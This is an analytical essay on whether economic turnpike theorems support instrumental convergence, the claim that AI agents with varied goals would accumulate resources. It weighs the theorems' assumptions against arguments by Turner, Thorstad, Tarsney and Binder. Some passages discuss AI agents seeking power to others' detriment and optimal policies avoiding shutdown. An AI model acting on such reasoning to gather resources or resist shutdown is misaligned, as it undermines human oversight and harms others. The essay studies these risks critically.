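# The Assumptions Behind Turnpike Theorems and Whether Resource-Seeking AI Agents Satisfy Them

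## What is a turnpike theorem, and why is it compared with resource-seeking in AI?

Turnpike theorems are results in the economics of growth. They concern a planner who runs a whole economy for a long time and wants it to hold a particular collection of goods, such as ships or grain, on the last day. Under the theorems' assumptions, if the horizon is long enough, a planner who wants ships and one who wants grain both do best by building up the same mix of goods, the one that grows fastest, for nearly all of that time. They turn to ships or grain only near the end. The name comes from the American word for a toll highway. Someone driving far enough takes the highway whatever the destination, even though it adds some miles at either end.

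A turnpike theorem is a result showing that optimal paths over a long horizon stay near one common path except for a bounded time near the start and the end. The pattern also appears outside economics, in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) describes how solutions with different starting points and horizons approach one steady state, stay close to it for most of the time and may leave it at the end. The property that matters most for a comparison with AI is goal-independence, meaning that agents with different final goals choose nearly the same path for most of the horizon.

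Instrumental convergence, an idea from writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, looks much like a turnpike theorem. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources. Stephen Omohundro proposed a list of such "basic AI drives" in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in 2012. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain aims because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Survival is the simplest case, since a destroyed machine can achieve nothing further. For resources, the stock example is an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The entry *instrumental convergence* on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong adds a second system that wants only diamonds.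 An observer who didn't know which of these two goals a superintelligent agent had could still guess, with some confidence, that it would try to get more matter, energy and computation.

The comparison is attractive because Bostrom's claim began as an informal argument, whereas a turnpike theorem has been proved. But the proof relies on restrictive assumptions. The technology must never change, and it must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two feasible production plans is also feasible. The economy must be closed, with nobody outside to trade with or take from. A single optimizer must control the whole economy and have no rivals. No AI agent will operate in exactly these conditions, so the usefulness of the comparison depends on which assumptions the conclusion needs, and on whether the analogy gets weaker or stronger when one of them fails.

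### The final-state problem

The oldest version of the theorem concerns a final-state problem, in which a planner chooses how to accumulate goods over time and only the stocks held at the last date matter. Consumption counts only as an input to production, so bread for the workforce is treated like coal for a furnace.

The setting is a model of an economy with many goods and production processes, which John von Neumann published in 1937. Each process turns stocks at the start of a period into other stocks at the end. One period's outputs are the next period's only inputs. Labour is produced by processes that use up consumption goods, and there is no land or ore that could run out. Returns are constant, so doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a fastest rate of balanced growth, in which all stocks rise in the same proportion. The fixed proportions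 that allow this fastest growth are called the von Neumann ray, because fixed proportions form a straight line out from the origin on a graph with one axis for each good. The growth factor is the number by which one period of balanced growth multiplies the stocks.

Paul Samuelson had the idea that the ray might also be the best route to somewhere else. He wrote his first turnpike paper in 1949 as a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, but did not publish it until 1966. According to *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s*, a history of this work, he was inspired by von Neumann's article, published in English in 1945. Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow named the conjecture in their 1958 book, *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*. Their proof covered two sectors and paths close to the ray, and it was not quite complete.

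Better proofs appeared in 1961, two of them in the same issue of the *Review of Economic Studies*. Michio Morishima proved the theorem for economies in which each process makes a single good. Radner (1961), in *Prices and the Turnpike*, allowed processes with several outputs and paths that start far from the ray. He argued from the value that a planner loses by staying away from the ray.

### Two planners and two goods

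An economy with two goods is enough to show the effect. Making one unit of either good uses up 0.2 units of that good and 0.4 units of the other. Production takes one period, and stocks not used in production perish.

One planner wants 1,000 units of good 1 on the last day and has no use for good 2. One period earlier, she needs 200 units of good 1 and 400 of good 2 as inputs. To produce those, she needs 0.2 × 200 + 0.4 × 400 = 200 units of good 1 and 0.4 × 200 + 0.2 × 400 = 160 units of good 2 the period before. The same calculation gives the amounts she needs in each earlier period. A second planner, who wants 1,000 units of good 2 instead, needs the same amounts with the goods swapped.

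| Periods before the end | First planner's stocks (good 1; good 2) | Share of good 1, first planner | Share of good 1, second planner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000; 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 200; 400 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 200; 160 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 104; 112 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 65.6; 64 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Four periods from the end, the planners hold nearly the same mix of goods. One period from the end, their holdings differ a good deal, and, oddly, each holds mostly the good she does not want.

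The gap shrinks by a factor of three with every step back, and the reason lies in the inputs. A unit of either good uses 0.6 units of input in all, so each step back multiplies the total stock by 0.6. An excess of one good over the other shrinks faster than that. One extra unit of good 1 calls for 0.2 of good 1 and 0.4 of good 2, which leaves an excess of only 0.2, and on the other side. So the excess falls to a fifth while the total falls to three fifths, and as a fraction of the total the excess falls to a third. (The change of side is why the shares in the table swing back and forth across one half.)

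Since the shares approach one half, the von Neumann ray here is equal amounts of the two goods. Three units of each are just enough to make five of each, because 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. The growth factor is therefore 5/3, or about 1.67 per period. No other mix can grow faster, because every unit of output uses 0.6 units of input whatever the mix.

An unbalanced mix of goods leads to waste. If the first planner has four periods and starts with 50 units of each good, she can finish with about 762 units of good 1, the only good she wants. If she starts with the same total of 100 units, but 90 are good 1 and 10 are good 2, she can finish with about 156. The shortage of good 2 leaves nearly 80 units of good 1 unused in the first period, and they perish.

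The length of the horizon hardly affects any of this. Over ten periods or a thousand, good 1's share is more than one percentage point away from one half only on the last day and in the three periods before it. A bad starting mix adds an adjustment at the beginning, which takes a single period in this economy.

Different goals lead to the same stocks only where the means of production overlap, and the two planners agree because each good is used to make the other. Suppose instead that making a unit of each good took 0.6 units of itself and none of the other. The growth factor would still be 5/3, but each planner would hold only the good they wanted throughout.

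The general result is similar. In the abstract to a later printing of *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, Radner (1973) states that all best paths must be close to the von Neumann path except possibly for a finite number of periods, and that this number does not depend on the length of the path. He names the two conditions he considers most restrictive. First, the planner's preferences over final states must be homogeneous, so that her taste for one mix over another does not change with scale. This excludes a planner who wants a fixed amount of something and no more. Second, at the prices in von Neumann's equilibrium, the ray must be the only direction of growth that earns the maximum profit, which in that equilibrium is zero.

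The two-good economy fails the second condition, because at equal prices both processes, and every mix of them, just break even after interest. It still has a turnpike because the gap that shrinks backwards in time grows forwards. A planner who starts away from the ray and tries to use all her stocks sees the imbalance triple every period, until she runs short of one good. This is an economy of Morishima's kind, with one good per process, and it shows that more than one set of assumptions can lead to a turnpike.

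A second family of theorems descends from Frank Ramsey's 1928 study of how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey's planner values consumption along the way, and her path leads towards the stock that gives the highest sustainable utility. Goal-independence is narrower in this family. Planners share a turnpike even if they begin with different stocks or must leave different stocks behind, but generally not if they enjoy different things, because what they enjoy determines which stock is best. For agents with different final goals, the final-state version therefore better supports the comparison with resource-seeking, provided that those goals are about what the agents hold at the end.

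### Where AI comes in

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) link turnpike theory to AI in one sentence of the related-work review in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their paper aims to turn instrumental convergence into theorems, and the review gives examples of earlier work on convergence. One is turnpike theory, which they describe as the study of how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. The others are the separate evolution of flight in different animals and the edge detectors that computer-vision networks reliably learn.

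Their own mathematics instead concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A state's power is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, so its starting state has more power. They prove that certain symmetries in the environment make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep more options open. Being shut down usually means entering a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

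A turnpike theorem is stronger than Turner and colleagues' result in one respect, because it covers every admissible goal and not just most of them. It also has a different subject, since their agent gains power by keeping states within reach, while the planner in a turnpike theorem gains it by making stocks grow.

The analogy between the two literatures bundles together three claims, and support for one of them need not be support for the others:

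- (a) Agents with different goals act alike.
- (b) What they do is accumulate.
- (c) Their accumulation sets them against others.

The classical theorem supports (a), goal-independence. It also supports (b), but this is unsurprising, because a planner who values only final stocks would build up stocks anyway, and the theorem only identifies which ones. It has no bearing on (c), because the model contains no other agents. Two planners could each run a separate closed economy, both close to the ray for nearly the whole time, without ever interacting.

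Yet (c) is the claim that makes instrumental convergence alarming. Turner and colleagues conjecture, in a passage that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes and criticizes, that optimal agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". It is easy to see how (a) might feed into this. If everyone wants the same mix of goods, everyone wants the same goods. But whether that ends in conflict depends on whether the parties can make more of them, whether they can trade, and how cheap it is to take things by force. Von Neumann's model has room for the first of these only. (The AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a model in which an agent can drain resources from places it does not care about.)

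### Useful things and pursued things

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects at an earlier point, before other agents enter the argument. He had already made the case in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024). He argues that Bostrom's statement conflates two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents realize a wide range of final goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

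This is a serious problem for the turnpike analogy. A final-state planner cares only about the last day's stocks, so she has no scruples about means and does whatever is useful to her. Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit coincide in the model only because the problem is defined that way. One could try to include a scruple by counting a robbed bank as a feature of the final state, but the planner would then care about something other than stocks, and the theorem would no longer cover her.

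Two of Thorstad's other arguments against Turner and colleagues do not transfer to a turnpike theorem, which holds for each admissible goal separately and does not count goals. The first is that counting reward functions tells us little about any actual agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would be a robber if the numbers were swapped, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. The second argument adds a "Dreamland" to the agent's environment, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter and never leave. If most reward functions favour keeping options open, most should send the agent there. Then either the danger has an easy fix, or the number of available states is a poor guide to behaviour.

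The best reply to the main objection is the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers both Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow. Gallow accepts that some instrumental aims are convergent but does not think that power is among them. Tarsney considers an agent that maximizes expected utility, and draws its utility function at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other. More power means a wider choice of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that a second option offers and some others too, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the first. If it widens the range in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might do under some idealization, a random agent chooses it with probability one. This is because an agent that is not indifferent between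 all outcomes would like to move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the wider range always leaves room for that. Such an agent will even run a small enough risk of an outcome it dislikes to reach the more powerful position.

These results concern what agents choose, and for expected-utility maximizers they close the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. But Tarsney concedes that they apply to few real choices. Most actions rule out some possibilities that other actions leave open, so neither option's range contains the other's. Robbing the bank, for example, brings in money but removes every future in which one did not rob it. Tarsney tries a looser definition of power, under which one range counts as larger if it would contain the other after some relabelling of outcomes. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger range as the smaller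 one, but not necessarily more likely. He also proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. He argues that agents are easier to predict when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

The difficulty with ranking largely disappears in von Neumann's economy. With four periods to go, both planners prefer 50 units of each good to 90 of one and 10 of the other, whichever good is more plentiful, and they would give up about the same amount to get it even though their goals are opposed. Tarsney cannot show this much for agents in general. The theorem does so by restricting both what the agent can want and what its world allows, and Thorstad would reject the first restriction. He is unsure whether a system that people have designed and trained would resemble the planner who cares only about the last day or the man who leaves the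 bank alone. Tarsney, who uses a random utility function to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, does not claim to know either. He writes that it is unclear whether reliably removing bad default tendencies from AI agents will be hard.

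## Where does the proof use each assumption?

In his 1961 proof, Radner assigns every good a price such that the total value of the stocks can never grow faster than the growth factor. In each period away from the von Neumann ray, the planner loses a share of that value and can never recover it. If she stayed away too long, she would finish with less than if she had gone straight to the ray, so her path could not have been the best. The argument has four steps, and the assumptions enter at different points.

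The earlier two-good economy cannot illustrate it, because every mix of goods there breaks even. In a second economy, the planner again uses two goods as inputs, but one can partly substitute for the other. Total output is 2.4 times the square root of the product of the two input amounts, and she can divide it between the goods however she likes. Inputs of 50 and 50 yield 120 units, while 90 and 10 yield only 72. The ray consists of equal amounts of the two goods, and the growth factor is 1.2.

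### Step one: prices that cap growth

In *The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem*, Panek (2021) states the assumptions in modern form. If two production processes are feasible, so is any combination of them at any scale, which implies both convexity and constant returns. Producing anything requires some input, and the planner can always throw goods away. The fastest balanced growth produces some of every good, and its growth factor is above 1.

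Let g be the largest factor by which the economy can grow in balance. For each process, subtract g times the inputs from the outputs, good by good. The difference is positive for goods in which the process beats growth at factor g and negative for goods in which it falls short. No process can have a positive difference for every good, because the economy could then grow in balance faster than g.

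Convexity turns this fact into prices. Plot each result as a point on a graph with one axis for each good. Since the planner can combine processes, the points form a region with no dents, and the region never enters the corner of the graph where every good is in surplus. A flat surface through the origin can then separate the region from that corner. The tilt of the surface gives each good a price, and at those prices every feasible process satisfies

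value of outputs ≤ g × value of inputs.

With constant returns, the same ceiling applies at every scale. An economy that grows by a factor of 1.2 per period is more than 80 million times its original size after 100 periods, and the proof still uses the same prices and the same g.

These prices don't require a market. An agent that owned everything could calculate them from the technology alone. In the example economy both goods have a price of 1, and the ceiling holds because twice the square root of the product of two nonnegative numbers is never more than their sum.

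### Step two: a minimum loss away from the ray

The ceiling alone would allow every process to break even, and the economy could then spend time away from the ray without losing value. Radner therefore assumes that only the ray breaks even. The example economy satisfies this. Inputs in a ratio of 60 to 40 produce 2% less value than the same total would on the ray. The loss is about 10% at 72 to 28 and 40% at 90 to 10.

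The proof needs slightly more than a positive loss. If the losses could dwindle towards zero while the mix stayed well away from the ray, a planner could stay off it indefinitely at little cost. Radner's lemma rules this out: for any distance from the ray, there is a fixed minimum fraction that every mix at least that far away must lose. With constant returns, the size of a process makes no difference to the fraction it loses, so it is enough to look at processes whose inputs add up to one unit. Among those at least the chosen distance from the ray, one has the smallest loss, and uniqueness guarantees that this loss is above zero. (The proof also uses two technical conditions here. The ban on getting something from nothing keeps outputs finite, and the set of feasible processes must include its own boundary.)

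Call the minimum loss d. Since the economy is closed, each period's inputs come only from the previous period's outputs, so a loss in one period lowers the ceiling for all later ones. A path of T periods, n of them off the ray, must satisfy

final value ≤ (1 − d)ⁿ × gᵀ × initial value.

### Step three: a path the planner could have taken

The next step needs a feasible path to compare with the best one. If the planner starts with some of every good, she can throw away whatever does not fit the ray's proportions and let the rest grow by g every period. For example, if she starts with 90 units of good 1 and 10 of good 2, she can discard 80 units of good 1 and keep 10 of each. After T periods she would have 10 × 1.2ᵀ units of each.

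This is a wasteful way to start, but the path only has to be possible. It is possible because the planner controls all the stocks, nobody takes any of them, and the ray's process works equally well in every period. If she lacked one of the ray's goods, she would first have to make it. If the technology allows that, making the good delays the comparison path by a fixed number of periods but doesn't otherwise weaken the argument.

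### Step four: the bound

By the planner's own standard, the best path must do at least as well as the comparison path. Let c be the comparison path's final score, as a fraction of the highest score that the ceiling from step one would permit. Both of these grow in proportion to gᵀ, so gᵀ cancels when one divides by the other, and the horizon disappears from the comparison. What remains is

(1 − d)ⁿ ≥ c, or n ≤ log c ÷ log (1 − d).

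Suppose the planner in the example wants only good 1. The comparison path gives her 10 × 1.2ᵀ units of it, and the ceiling on total value is 100 × 1.2ᵀ, so c is one tenth. A period counts as off the ray if either good makes up more than about 72% of the inputs, which makes d 10%. Since 0.9²¹ is about 0.109 and 0.9²² is about 0.098, at most 21 periods can be off the ray. At least 29 periods must therefore be near the ray if the horizon is 50 periods, and at least 4,979 if it is 5,000.

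The bound is loose, since this planner's best path is off the ray only in the first period, when she has to use her starting stocks of 90 and 10. She divides the 72 units of output equally between the two goods, stays on the ray, and takes all of the last period's output as good 1. She ends up with six times as much as the comparison path would have given her.

The bound also depends on how close to the ray a path must be to count as near it. If a path counts as near only when neither good exceeds 60% of inputs, the minimum loss falls to 2% and the bound rises to 112 periods. That is still a strong result for a horizon of 5,000 periods, but it is no restriction for a horizon of 50. An argument that uses the theorem to predict an agent's behavior must therefore show that the agent's horizon is long compared with the bound.

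The table sets each assumption against the steps that use it.

| Assumption | Steps | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Convex technology | 1 | There may be no prices at which g caps the growth of every process |
| Constant returns | 1 to 4 | The ceiling and the ray can change as the economy gets larger |
| Only the ray breaks even | 2 | Time off the ray may cost nothing |
| Unchanging technology | 2 to 4 | The growth factor varies, and gᵀ need not cancel |
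| Closed economy | 2, 3 | Supplies from outside can lift a path above the ceiling, and losses to outsiders can drag the comparison path down |
| Full control by one agent | 3 | Someone else may block the comparison path |
| One objective that scales with the stocks | 4 | No single ranking selects the path, or c shrinks as the horizon grows |

The final inequality depends only on a ceiling on growth, a minimum loss for leaving some path, and a feasible alternative that never falls more than a fixed factor below the ceiling. Radner's assumptions give all three, but other assumptions can too. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) shows this by using value losses in a model that changes over time and need not have a best balanced path.

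### When the off-ray periods occur

Radner's bound limits how many periods are off the ray but not when they occur. It does not rule out a planner leaving the ray for a few periods in the middle of the horizon and then returning. Hukukane Nikaido proved a stronger version in 1964, in which all the periods off the ray fall near the start or the end.

A planner who leaves the ray in the middle of the plan and later returns ends up with less than if she had stayed near it. Suppose she is close to the ray at two dates but moves away in between, losing 10% of the value she could have had. At the first date she could instead discard the few goods that do not fit the ray, and then stay on it. If she loses less than 5% to the mismatch at each date, she reaches the second date with more of every good than the excursion would have left her, because 0.95 × 0.95 is more than 0.9. So once she has come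 close enough to the ray, she stays near it until the last date she is that close. By Radner's bound, applied to this narrower distance, the first such date is within a fixed number of periods of the start and the last is within a fixed number of the end.

Nikaido's version is more useful for a comparison with AI because someone who observed an agent in the middle of a long horizon could predict its mix of stocks without knowing its goal. Radner's version supports a prediction only about most periods, so the prediction might not hold in the period observed.

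### Which goals qualify

Step four assumes that the planner's preference over final states is homogeneous, which is the first of the two conditions Radner considered most restrictive. The step needs this assumption because it compares final stocks whose size depends on the horizon. If the planner's preferences changed with scale, c could be one tenth at 50 periods and one millionth at 5,000, and the bound would then grow with the horizon.

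Homogeneity allows an agent to value each additional unit less than the last. The model has no uncertainty, so only the ranking of final states matters. An agent whose score keeps rising toward a limit it never reaches ranks collections of paperclips the same way as an agent whose score is proportional to their number.

The condition does exclude goals that the agent can fully satisfy. Suppose a planner in the example economy starts with 50 units of each good, has 50 periods, and wants 1,000 units of good 1 and nothing more. In every period after the first, she could put 74% of her inputs into one good and 26% into the other, which is outside the 72% limit, and still finish with nearly 1,500 units. She has no reason to prefer the ray, because every path that reaches 1,000 is equally good. Bostrom has argued that an AI with a limited goal might keep gathering resources anyway, to be more certain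 that it had succeeded. That may be right, but this theorem cannot support it, because the planner already knows what every path will produce.

A turnpike theorem can still apply to some limited goals if the agent is impatient. Panek studies a planner who must reach a fixed target, with at least a given amount of each good, in the shortest possible time. He had earlier proved that her path is near the ray except for a number of periods that does not depend on how distant the target is, provided the largest quantity in the target never exceeds some fixed multiple of the smallest. The 2021 paper adds that if the best path is unique and lands exactly on the ray before the final stretch, it stays there except possibly in the last period. This result requires the target to have nearly the ray's proportions, with a mismatch no larger than one period's growth. In an economy with a growth factor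 of 1.2 and a ray of equal amounts, a target of 1,200 and 1,000 would qualify, but 1,300 and 1,000 would not.

Panek's theorems also require the target to contain more of every good than the planner started with, so they do not cover an agent that wants 1,000 paperclips and nothing else. In the example economy, such an agent would still stay near the ray if it wanted to reach its target as quickly as possible. Starting from 50 units of each good, it needs at least 13 periods to reach 1,000 units of good 1, and to finish in 13 it can lose only about 6.5% of the possible value along the way. If it is in no hurry, it can stray from the ray almost as much as it likes.

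Step four can also fail if the planner values only something that the ray does not supply. Suppose she cares only whether one particular old forest is still standing on the last day. Stocks of other goods, however large, add nothing to her score, so c is zero and there is no bound. But if she can make the good she wants from the ray's goods in the last few periods, the comparison path can end with that conversion, and c is above zero.

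If a goal mixes the two kinds, whether the proof works depends on how the agent weighs them. Suppose a planner wants good 1 but also values the forest's survival as much as a million units of good 1. This preference is not homogeneous, but the proof needs only a small repair. With initial stocks of 100 units and a growth factor of 1.2, a million units is less than 1% of the ceiling from period 76 onwards. For any horizon at least that long, allowing for the forest lowers c from 0.10 to no less than 0.09 and raises the bound from 21 periods to 22. The repair fails if the planner would not harm the forest for any amount of good 1 and the ray's process uses up the forest. She then cannot take the comparison path, so the proof no longer gives a bound.

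In Thorstad's bank robbery example, a scruple with a fixed weight has little effect on the planner's path over a long enough horizon, because the stocks at stake keep growing and the weight does not. But an absolute scruple can keep her off the path for good. So to judge whether the theorem is a useful guide to an AI system, we need to know not only that the system has some concern for other things, but also whether that concern grows with the amount at stake.

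### When several mixes break even

The other condition Radner singled out, that only the ray breaks even, is stronger than requiring a single fastest ray. Suppose that making a unit of each good takes 0.6 units of the other good and none of itself. Equal amounts are then the only mix that can grow in balance. But a planner who wants 1,000 units of good 1 needs 600 units of good 2 one period earlier, 360 units of good 1 the period before that, and so on back to the start. At every date, a planner who wants good 2 needs whichever good the first planner doesn't. Neither planner's stocks ever approach the ray, and neither planner loses value by staying away from it. Goal-independence therefore fails completely, even though the economy is convex and closed, with constant returns and unchanging technology.

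Rays can also tie exactly, as in the earlier case of two goods that each reproduce only themselves at the same rate. Panek calls a set of tied rays a multilane turnpike.

Steps one, three and four still work in these cases, but step two now penalizes only the mixes that lose value. *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (McKenzie, 1963) proves that efficient paths then converge to a facet that contains the ray. The facet is a flat face of the set of feasible processes, and every process on it breaks even. If every path of stocks that stays on the facet approaches the ray, efficient paths spend only a small fraction of the horizon away from the ray. This guarantee is weaker than Radner's, which limits the time away from the ray to a fixed number of periods.

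A facet may be enough for instrumental convergence, which concerns broad kinds of resources, not exact proportions. Suppose two designs of power plant allow equally fast growth, and both need a lot of steel. Agents with different goals might then build different plants, but they would all want steel. The tie would undermine the comparison only if the tied mixes had little in common, as when each good reproduces only itself.

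Exact ties are unlikely in practice, since a slight change in any input requirement would break them, but near-ties are harder to dismiss. If each period off the ray loses only 1% and c is still one tenth, the bound is 229 periods, and the best plan can stay off the ray that long. Suppose a planner can start with one unit of either of two goods. The good she wants reproduces itself 1% more slowly than the ray's good, and on the last day she could trade ten units of the ray's good for one unit of it. She does better to accumulate the slower good from the start unless the horizon is at least 230 periods.

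## What does a turnpike calculation for an automated economy assume?

Radner's bound counts periods, so it doesn't give the number of years an agent would spend off the ray, or the goods the ray would contain in a real economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates both for a United States in which machines do all the work. In Part 1 he calculates the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow in balance. In Part 2 he estimates how soon today's economy could reach that rate, explicitly relying on the turnpike theorem.

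### From purchase records to a growth rate

Binder starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables give him 398 sectors and show, for example, how many cents' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of cars. Other government data give the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of annual output, and how fast they wear out. Every dollar of output then has one of five uses:

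output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption + exports.

To find the fastest growth, the calculation sets consumption and exports to zero, so all output left after materials and replacements becomes new capital. With only one sector, the growth rate would be this remainder per dollar of output, divided by the capital needed per dollar of annual capacity. Suppose a dollar of output uses 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and a dollar of annual capacity takes 80 cents of capital. The remaining 40 cents pays for 50 cents of new annual capacity, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year.

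With many sectors, the surplus must also consist of the right capital goods. Let the matrices A, D and K hold the materials, replacements and capital that each sector needs per dollar of output. Binder looks for a mix of sectors v and a growth rate r that satisfy

(I − A − D)v = rKv,

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is the surplus of each good, and the right side is the new capital that all the sectors need if they are to grow together at rate r. The solution with a positive amount of every good is the von Neumann ray. Growth compounds continuously here, so a rate of 0.56 a year means a growth factor of about 1.75 and a doubling time of 1.2 years.

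Binder treats labour as a form of capital, made up of robots and servers. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body, running almost around the clock, does the physical work of about four full-time employees. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the thinking of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on a median estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

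If labour were free, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year. Paying for robots and servers lowers it to 0.56, and running all plants around the clock, with breaks for maintenance, raises it to 0.79. In Binder's table in Part 1, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lowers the rate at current plant hours from 0.56 to 0.33 and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. This seems to contradict his later magazine article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), where he writes that even a tenfold rise would not affect the growth rate significantly.

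The ray consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery rises from 1.1% of US output to 17.1% of output on the ray, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Data centres account for only 0.5%, but computers in this model only replace workers. An AI agent that could also use them to find better techniques would presumably want more computing power.

### Reaching the ray from today's economy

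The United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machines, to grow at these rates immediately. It is like the planner who started with 90 units of one good and 10 of the other. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the adjustment as a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Binder merges the sectors into 71 because the detailed version takes too long to solve.

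At each moment the planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and which new capital to build. No sector can produce more than its installed capital allows. The planner can build new capital only from the output left after materials, replacements and consumption. Binder holds consumption at today's level so that living standards do not fall. He measures progress by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy and utilities are the slowest of the essential sectors to expand.

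| | Free labour | Priced labour | Priced labour, capital running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate on the ray, per year | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Years until energy output doubles | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Years until it reaches four times today's level | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Years until it reaches eight times today's level | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

With priced labour, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 the second and 1.5 the third, compared with 1.3 years per doubling on the ray. It reaches eight times today's level in 7.7 years, whereas growth at the ray's rate from the start would have taken 3.9. The unsuitable starting mix and the duty to keep supplying consumers therefore cause a delay of nearly four years. That is a small part of a fifty-year plan, but a planner with a five-year deadline would spend most of her time adjusting.

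Starting small delays growth less than one might expect. In a simpler model, Binder assumes that investors put a fixed share of national output into an autonomous sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what the country now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1%.

Binder also lets the planner scrap existing buildings and machines for parts, since the country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets. Scrapping them makes energy output double a few months sooner at most. Most of the surplus capital is housing and similar assets, which are little use for building factories, and much of the rest produces things that people need. Those needs would not restrain an agent indifferent to living standards, so the result is only limited evidence that such an agent would leave existing capital alone.

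### Construction lags and depletion

The basic model assumes that new capital is productive immediately. If capital in the one-sector example instead takes a year to come into use, an economy growing at rate r will be eʳ times larger by then, so it must set aside capital now for next year's larger economy. The growth rate must then satisfy r = 0.4 ÷ (0.8 × eʳ), which gives about 0.35 a year instead of 0.5.

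In the 398-sector model with plants running around the clock, a one-year lag for structures alone lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.60. In the transition model, an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, which Binder considers realistic, delays the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to about 4. With a full-year lag and reinvestment capped at 30% of output, the doubling takes 6.7 years. Lags affect every planner, so they do not weaken the case for goal-independence, but each planner needs longer to reach the ray and to convert its goods at the end.

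Depletion is harder to fit into a turnpike model because von Neumann's economy has no ore or oil that could run out. Binder approximates it by raising the capital that mining needs per unit of output and recalculating the ray. Doubling that requirement for all mining, including oil and gas, lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, and multiplying it by ten lowers the rate to 0.32. Combining the doubled requirement with lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment gives a rate of 0.59, or a doubling time of 1.2 years.

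Oil is the main difficulty. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, and that doubling the world economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, while expanding it fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion. The economy would therefore have to switch to other energy sources. At projected 2030 costs, the growth rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply.

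The transition model omits depletion, even though energy output in its runs reaches eight times today's level. The later rows of the table therefore assume a change of fuel that the model does not include. An economy that runs on cheap oil also has a different ray from one that runs on reactors, so a planner who used up the oil would have to switch rays.

### Does the planner's goal matter?

A linear program needs an objective. Binder mentions the most electricity and the most shoes as possible goals, then writes that "the choice turns out not to matter much", citing the turnpike theorem. The program he describes has only one goal, to maximize the size of the final economy in the ray's proportions, though "turns out" suggests that he tried several. In the two-good economy, a planner with this goal would want equal amounts of both goods on the last day. Her path would naturally lead to equal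 amounts, so we could learn nothing from it about a planner who wanted only one of them.

This is a reasonable shortcut for estimating how fast an economy could grow. But the calculation applies the turnpike theorem, so it does not test goal-independence. A test would need at least two runs with different goals, perhaps electricity in one and shoes in the other, and would compare their stocks year by year. The date when the two paths separated would be especially useful for the comparison with AI, because until then an observer could not infer the agent's goal from what it was accumulating.

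The two runs would probably agree for most of a long enough horizon, because imbalances seem likely to grow until some good runs short, as in the first two-good economy. An imbalance could last indefinitely only through a coincidence in the numbers. Radner's proof doesn't apply here, because it requires that only the ray break even. Each sector in this model has only one technique, so at the equilibrium prices any mix of sectors earns the same return as the ray, as long as the planner uses all her capacity and wastes nothing. Without the extra runs, nobody knows how many years before the end the shoe planner would have to start building her shoe factories.

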